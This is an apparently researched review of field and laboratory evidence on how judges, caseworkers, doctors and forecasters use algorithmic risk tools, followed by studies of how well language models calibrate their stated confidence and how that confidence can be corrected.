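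Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, and by her estimate they used them in about 80% of cases. The recommendation introduced that month applied only to defendants at low or moderate risk, so she compared them with high-risk defendants before and after the change. In cases near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself increased decisions not to set money bail by 30% to 40%. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because many defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

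The most telling cases were minor charges against defendants with no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about these people from the score, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Her comparison also can't rule out that judges were deferring to the state's policy rather than to an algorithm. Under either explanation, people can follow a tool more closely without believing it more.

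Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. The tool's recommendation changed at a cutoff score, so *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) could compare people just on either side of it, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion (no time behind bars) were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion.

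Overall, the tool did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to prison or jail. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. If judges had learned something new from the scores, this change in sentencing should have reduced reoffending, but there was no robust sign that it did. The later journal version by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), under the same title, also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

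Part of the reason is that judges were lenient to the young. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
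| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

A judge who is lenient to a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves a second chance. An experimenter would be wrong to count this as under-reliance on the score. However, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. The racial gap in sentences did not measurably change statewide, but it widened in the courts where the score had the most influence.

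Judges also seemed to use the score less over the years, perhaps because it gave them little information. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many defendants by risk.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested its bail tool in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court received the tool's output for a randomly selected group of defendants at their first hearings, but not for the rest. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scored the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turned the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature.

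A first analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found hints that the tool made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it scored as risky.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 cases from the trial to test whether the tool had made decisions more accurate. Randomisation let them get around the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 defendants without the tool and 1,000 with it. She releases 750 from each group on a signature, and 600 of those released without the tool behave well, compared with 630 of those released with it. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave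 well if released. She must therefore have set bail for about 30 fewer of them when she had the tool, even though nobody can count how many of them faced bail in either group. The number of released people who get into trouble, which can be counted, also falls by 30, from 150 to 120.

In the real data, the tool made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in half of the cases and made the recommended decision in 76% of those, compared with 70% of the cases where the judge didn't see it. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the tool, but by these figures it is the rate of agreement when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation.

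The tool was also harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Following the tool automatically would have led to more needless bail, with no clear fall in the number of offenders missed. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were clearly better unless one thinks that missing an offender is about three times as bad as setting bail needlessly. Many people would think it is worse than that, and on their view the data don't show whether the judge or the tool did better. The researchers also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model, which was harsher than the judge and less accurate.

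*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the county's final report, covers the whole trial with two years of follow-up. The tool changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose scores the court saw committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial gaps did not change either.

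Danser and colleagues think the score may have predicted badly in Dane County. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, and assuming the 5% are spread evenly, even the 13-point shift among people who scored 5 would have changed the behaviour of fewer than one in a hundred of them. The trial could not have detected so small an effect. The trial is good evidence that the tool did little for this county, but weak evidence about how well judges use a score when their decisions affect the outcome more.

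### Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

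The better judges seem to have picked out facts that mattered. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, while the weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, so the better 10% are about six people, and the account of what made them better is tentative.

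A 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also suggested that judges predict badly. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. Stevenson and Doleac reply that such studies may mistake judges' other goals for errors in prediction. Kleinberg's team had chosen bail decisions partly to avoid this problem, since the law governing them required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But a judge who dislikes jailing teenagers probably dislikes it at a bail hearing too.

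The results from Dane County may differ from Kleinberg's because the county used a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. Whether a judge should defer to an algorithm depends on the algorithm.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced workers respond to wrong scores from a risk tool. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. Reports with the highest scores for the risk of a child's removal from home are labelled "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

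For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
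| Labelled mandatory, but recalculated as not mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was right or too high | about 30% |

The workers still paid attention to the tool. After the launch, the chance of investigation rose from 58% to 71% for reports that deserved the mandatory label by the recalculated score. But the workers' decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the wrong ones on their screens. When investigators visited families in the 11–15 band, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were noticing real danger.

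These errors were accidental, and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs, making decisions that affected real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore study a situation that no ethics board would let a researcher create.

On errors of omission, the study found that workers investigated around 30% of the reports shown with the lowest scores, so a low score did not stop them from looking further.

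Even workers who didn't notice that a score was wrong could still see the correct records in another system and hear the caller's account, and anyone who gave these some weight would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. This made the workers' errors less correlated with the tool's than if the workers had seen only the tool's inputs. There is no sign that the workers detected the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the screen had displayed the tool's inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

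The errors were probably easy ones, too. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and anyone who opens the file can see that a family history is missing. Such an error is more like the misspelt numbers that most people caught in the experiment on emissions figures than the errors that required understanding the rules. Workers were also much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, and nobody knows how many they would have investigated without it.

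Finally, these workers had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that new staff who have always had a score may be worse at reading the records.

Judges can follow wrong advice. American sentencing guidelines also advise judges, by recommending a range for the sentence. People work out these ranges by hand and sometimes get them wrong. Research by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, which Albright cites, found that ranges set too high or too low by mistake changed the sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in Maryland were more willing to accept mistakes that lowered the sentence for a violent offence than mistakes that raised it.

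### A trial in which the tool seems to have helped

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 participants at another county's child-protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random share of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases.

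Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury when the teams handling their cases could see the score. This figure came from hospital records, so it didn't depend on the agency's own view of its work. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

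The benefit therefore can't have come from following the score. Based on notes of the teams' discussions, Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a family's history quickly, leaving more time to discuss what the history couldn't show, such as a recent change at home. They also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They proposed their explanation after seeing the result, and they belong to a wider programme led partly by the tool's developer, so a second trial with the same outcome would strengthen the evidence considerably. Even so, this trial is the best field evidence that people and a risk tool can do better together than either does alone.

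### Whether doctors lose skill

People who get used to a tool may do worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres began using software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

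In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Loss of skill is only one explanation. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The centres did 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, which is lower than their unaided rate before it arrived. This suggests something else had changed, unless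 relying on the software also made the doctors worse when they had it.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out, and if so, they could probably recover by paying attention. A trial could test this by giving the software to a random half of a group of doctors for a year and then having all of them work without it.

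### Hurricane forecasters and fast feedback

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. It ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

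Hurricane forecasters compare the AI model with other models and then draw their own track. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared results from the 2026 season up to 6 September. The AI model's tracks beat the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and it did about as well on storm strength.

Forecasters who could see the model's output still did worse than if they had copied its tracks. This looks like ordinary underweighting of good advice, in a profession known for its calibration. But the data cover only part of one season, which contains few storms, and the forecasts for one storm tend to miss in the same direction. Forecasters also try not to move a track back and forth every six hours, even when doing so might be more accurate, because people deciding whether to evacuate would stop trusting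 it.

Forecasters who adjust a model's predictions have an advantage over judges because they can later check whether their changes reduced accuracy. If the model alone keeps doing better, a few seasons of scores will make that hard to ignore. A judge who jails an out-of-state defendant gets no such feedback, because no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

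From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Later that year a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which described how officials had treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of benefit over small paperwork mistakes. The government resigned in January 2021.

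*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the human reviewer at this stage was given a high score without any reason for it. A worker in Allegheny County could compare the score with the caller's story, but a Dutch official had only the file and could not tell why the model had marked it as suspicious. The official could then mistake any small error in the file for fraud.

The model was only partly to blame. The committee put much of the blame on a harsh law, on officials who applied it rigidly and on courts that let them. Officials also singled out many families without using the model. The official reports establish that families were harmed, but they don't show how many of them a reviewer would have cleared without a score, so the case is weaker evidence of automation bias than people often take it to be.

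### How the field compares with the laboratory

In both field studies and experiments, people usually move only part of the way towards a machine's advice. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions of reoffending in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, as the hurricane forecasters did.

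In experiments, pilots and radiologists often followed wrong advice, while in practice judges and hotline workers often overruled their tools. But people who often overrule a tool can still follow a lot of its bad advice, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi go too far in concluding that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. Suppose a tool is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a judge overrides it in 30 of the 100, chosen at random. She will reject 21 right recommendations and follow 21 wrong ones. Angelova's team found that most judges' overrides were about as good as random ones.

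De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the clash. Most research on automation bias uses tasks that already have a right answer, such as reading instruments or diagnosing a disease. Studies find that people avoid algorithms mostly when predicting what other people will do, where any adviser will often be wrong. Judges and hotline workers make predictions of this kind. They also have information that the tool lacks and goals that it doesn't account for, and experimenters usually remove both to keep the task simple.

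Experiments also rarely last long enough to show how reliance changes. Virginia's judges used their risk score less over time, while the Polish doctors may have come to rely on their software within three months. This may be because a doctor can check the marked spot and see at once whether the software was right, but a judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffended.

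## Tests of how well AI models know their own uncertainty

Reviewers who can't check a machine's output against the facts still want to know which outputs are doubtful, but most risk tools don't show this. Language models do give a confidence figure when asked, and researchers can compare these figures with the truth, much as Cooke did with his experts' ranges.

### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

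Suppose an engineer wants to know which of two plants had more valve errors last year. The simplest method is to ask a model for an answer and the percentage chance that it is right. If she wants the number of errors instead, she can ask for a range with a 90% chance of containing it.

A third method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word before picking one of the likelier ones. The engineer can ask the model whether the answer "plant A" is true and read off the probability of the word "true", if the company running the model makes it available. Finally, she can ask the original question twenty times. If 14 of the answers are "plant A", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. This measures only consistency, and a model that learned something false may repeat it all twenty times.

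Most tests measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Others measure its confidence before it attempts a task, which helps someone deciding whether to hand the task over. *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, averages five estimates from a model of its chance of completing a computing task.

### Scoring calibration and ranking

Say the model answers ten questions. It is 90% sure of five answers and gets four right, and 60% sure of the other five and gets two right. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

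calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model gets four of five answers right at 90% confidence and two of five right at 60% confidence, its expected calibration error is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Its Brier score, the measure Friedman used for the security officials, is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

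A model that said 60% every time and got the same six answers right would have a calibration error of zero and a slightly worse Brier score of 0.24. But its confidence would not help the engineer choose which answers to check, so researchers also measure ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model scores 0.71 and the second 0.5, the same as guessing. A reviewer with time to check only a few answers mostly needs good ranking, while an analyst who wants a probability for a fault tree needs calibration.

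### Ranges

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' ranges on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models gave their ranges in powers of ten, and their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. The main models were small, cheap ones: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok.

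Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty barely changed its hit rate, which was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Epstein and his co-authors suggest that each time the model answers, it considers a random subset of the possibilities and treats that subset as complete. If the subset holds about two-thirds of the probability, even a 99% range can't contain the truth much more often than that. This is close to Juslin's explanation for people, that they think of too few cases. The idea fits the figures but is still a hypothesis.

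As a remedy, Epstein's team read off the probability GPT-4o-mini gave to each power of ten and built a range from the most likely ones, much as Haran and colleagues built ranges from people's bins. This raised the hit rate of the 90% ranges from 63% to 85%, but the new ranges did worse on a score that penalises width as well as misses.

Larger models are better at judging their own uncertainty. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about later news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older articles before answering each question with a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

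| Model | Hit rate of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

If errors follow a normal curve, Gemini's ranges were about three-quarters as wide as they needed to be. DeepSeek's were about half as wide as needed, which is roughly the average that Lin and Wang found for Cooke's experts. But some questions were easier than real forecasts. One asked how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 from an Air India crash in June, and the models could search news up to August.

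Hit rates fell as the quantities grew. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer lay between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. McKenzie's students had similar trouble with IT industry figures in the billions. GPT-5.4's hit rate dropped to 68% when the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level. More reasoning time raised Claude Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65% to 73% but made no consistent difference to GPT-5.1's.

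### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering: GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but some individual gaps were much larger, with confidence either above or below accuracy.

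| Test | Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles for law-school entry | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles for law-school entry | GPT-o3 | 82% | 97% |
| School reading test | GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | All 11 | 34% | 10% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | All 11 | 81% | 92% |

In the last two rows, each model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death and gave the chance that its guess was close enough. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. This let them vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

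Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are, because their confidence changed less than their accuracy did. Someone who is always 80% sure will look overconfident on a test where she gets 60% right and underconfident on one where she gets 95%. The average gap of nine points between confidence and accuracy therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, and is a poor guide to how overconfident a model would be about a topic such as valve errors.

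Reasoning models adjusted their confidence better than the other models did. On the life-expectancy questions, their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the others. Memory may explain some of this, because about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear signs that the model had learned the life tables in training. The pattern of overconfidence on hard questions remained when the researchers excluded those answers.

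*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found the same pattern in a stronger model from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. On simple questions about charts, the model was 98% confident and got 97% right. On 41 harder questions about a folder of financial documents, it was still about 98% confident but got only about 82% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident about the charts and close to calibrated on the documents. This was a small test by one company, and Sánchez found that some of its conclusions depended on how the software marked the answers.

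On some tasks, a model's stated confidence may not indicate whether its answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. The task is narrow, but a user would have had no warning that the percentages were unreliable, because the models gave them as readily as on any other question.

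### Forecasting events

Questions about the future are useful for testing models because a model can't have memorised the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Of the answers that the models gave with more than 90% confidence, between 15% and 32% were wrong.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
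|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% |

Nel's calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.5, is almost certainly wrong. The prompt asked for the chance that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It answered "yes" only 69 times, yet 299 of its 300 figures were 50% or higher. A confident and correct "no" was therefore scored as a large error. The table avoids this problem and shows GPT-5.2 overconfident by 15 points and Claude by about 5. GPT-5.2 reasoned at great length, but the gap can't show that reasoning hurts calibration, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

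Models now match, or nearly match, very good human forecasters overall. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on an ongoing basis in ForecastBench. In 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress. Its later post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, said the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

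Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but different calibration, since one can make up for overconfidence by knowing more. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration.

### Predicting their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Newer Claude models overestimated theirs by less than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

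In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Each model could do half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, began accepting only about half of the contracts, and started to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. The models' choices were sensible given the chances of success they stated, so their stated confidence seems connected to how they act.

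A third experiment used about 500 longer tasks, and the models gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, even though working on the task could have shown them how hard it was. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The newest test of this kind used much harder problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or its statement was faulty. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on the remaining 87, and it solved nine of them, or 10%, in about three weeks.

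The model solved nine of the 87 open problems, a considerable achievement, but its forecasts of which ones it would solve were very poor. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, while answering 10% every time would have scored 0.093. The forecasts were better at ranking the problems, with a score of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

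The test probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence because the model chose only problems it gave a high chance of solving. If its estimates contain random errors, many of those problems will be ones it rated too high. The test also can't show whether the model would solve about 20% of the problems it rated at 20%. But people who ask a model what it can do for them select tasks in the same way, so they should expect it to succeed less often than it predicts.

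### Why models are overconfident

Companies first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this second stage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by about four percentage points, but the calibration error of the models' word probabilities rose by 0.13. Putting the question in the usual chat format added almost 0.03 more.

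Part of the reason may be that the people who rate the answers prefer ones that sound sure, so training rewards sounding sure, much as buyers rewarded the most confident advisers in Radzevick and Moore's experiment. Research that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite found that the automatic scoring systems used in this training favour confident answers, whether or not they are right. But this training can't be the whole explanation, because most of the models were badly calibrated even before the second stage when asked to state a percentage.

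Sanz-Guerrero's team also found what they call ownership bias. They showed a model an answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points.

The researchers supplied all four options in turn, so most of these "own" answers were wrong and the model would not have chosen them. The model might treat an answer in its own earlier reply as evidence for that answer, which would be reasonable if it had really written the reply. Even so, its confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. An engineer can easily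 copy the model's answer into a new conversation and ask about it there, which should reduce the overconfidence but not eliminate it.

### Correcting confidence from past errors

Analysts can also correct a model's confidence from its record. If the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, analysts can treat 90% as 70%. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve fitted to many past answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, it improved the Brier scores of forecasting programs by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This kind of correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it suits a model like ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, whose ranking was much better than its calibration.

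Conformal prediction does something similar for ranges. Suppose a model has given 90% ranges for valve errors at 19 plants, and the engineer knows the true figure for each plant.

1. For each plant, she measures how far the true figure lay outside the range. If it lay inside, she records its distance from the nearer limit as a negative number.
2. She sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest.
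3. She takes the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say it is 6.
4. She widens every new range by 6 at both ends, so 10 to 14 becomes 4 to 20.

The widened ranges will contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average. If the twentieth plant is like the other 19, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth, so there is an 18 in 20 chance that a widening of 6 is enough. This holds even if the model is poor. In the FermiEval tests, this correction brought hit rates close to the requested level. But each step of widening in those tests multiplies the upper limit by ten, so a range wide enough to be reliable can be too vague to use.

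The guarantee holds only if the new question is like the old ones, meaning that only chance decided which came first. An engineer has no guarantee if she corrects a model on routine valve errors and then asks about a reactor accident, or if the company updates the model after she corrects it. Anthropic reports, for instance, that its Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

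The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. Adding 6 to every range could produce a hit rate of 98% at ordinary plants and 82% at unusual ones, which might be the plants that worry her. The correction also needs at least 9 past cases for 90% ranges and 99 for 99% ranges. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), most such methods came close to a 90% hit rate when models graded summaries but fell short when models graded reasoning, possibly because there were too few past examples.

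Clemen and Lichtendahl's method for human experts works on the same principle. Savage's objection, that experts would adjust their answers in response, doesn't apply to a model unless its developers train it on the corrected scores.

### What users believe

Users rarely see these figures. They see a fluent paragraph, which can read the same whether the model's probability for the answer was 55% or 95%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had participants read models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers they accompanied were no more accurate.

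The model's word probabilities indicated its accuracy better than the readers' impressions did. The text left out uncertainty that was available at the source, as did the press interview before the L'Aquila earthquake. Printing a percentage may not solve the problem, since *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may put too much trust in a precise number.

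### Models compared with human experts

Models and experts both give ranges that are too narrow and lower their confidence too little when questions get harder. Models also round as people do. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, 91% of the confidence figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five. Models may have picked up some of these habits from the human writing they learned from, but overconfidence could also arise in any person or system with limited information and no indication of what is missing.

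The models in QuantSightBench had higher hit rates than most professionals in ordinary tests, such as McKenzie's IT experts at around 44%. The comparison isn't fair, because the models could search for information and the professionals answered from memory. A fair one would give both groups the same questions and sources.

The clearest difference from testing human experts is that models can answer far more questions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) put 10,000 reasoning problems to each of five models, producing about seven times as many scored answers as all of Cooke's newer panels combined. Through luck alone, the hit rate of a perfectly calibrated expert will typically be off by nine or ten percentage points with ten questions, but by only about one with 1,000. Measuring a 90% hit rate to within five points takes about 140 questions, which a model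 can answer in minutes. Researchers can also ask a model the same question again with one word changed, whereas a person would remember the first version.

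## Trials of measures that help people judge machine advice

A hospital may know how often its AI model is wrong but still depend on its doctors to notice which answers are wrong. In experiments, people have mostly done this too poorly for the person and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without one, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second comparison slightly understates how well the combinations did, because the higher of two measured scores is likely to be higher partly by luck.

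The result depended heavily on who was better. Where people alone beat the AI alone, the pair beat both, by 0.46 of a standard deviation. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one research team, which used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
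| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If we assume that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that people kept any answer the AI agreed with, we can estimate how often they chose correctly when they and the AI disagreed. For hotel reviews they chose correctly about 60% of the time, although always siding with the AI would have been right 69% of the time. For birds they chose correctly about 86% of the time, compared with only 61% if they had always kept their own answer. Someone who can recognise the bird has a way of telling which answer is wrong, which someone close to guessing about a review lacks.

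Pairs of people and AI fell short when people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers of risk scores do. Pairs seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so AI alone probably now outperforms people alone on more tasks, and pairs did badly on tasks of that kind.

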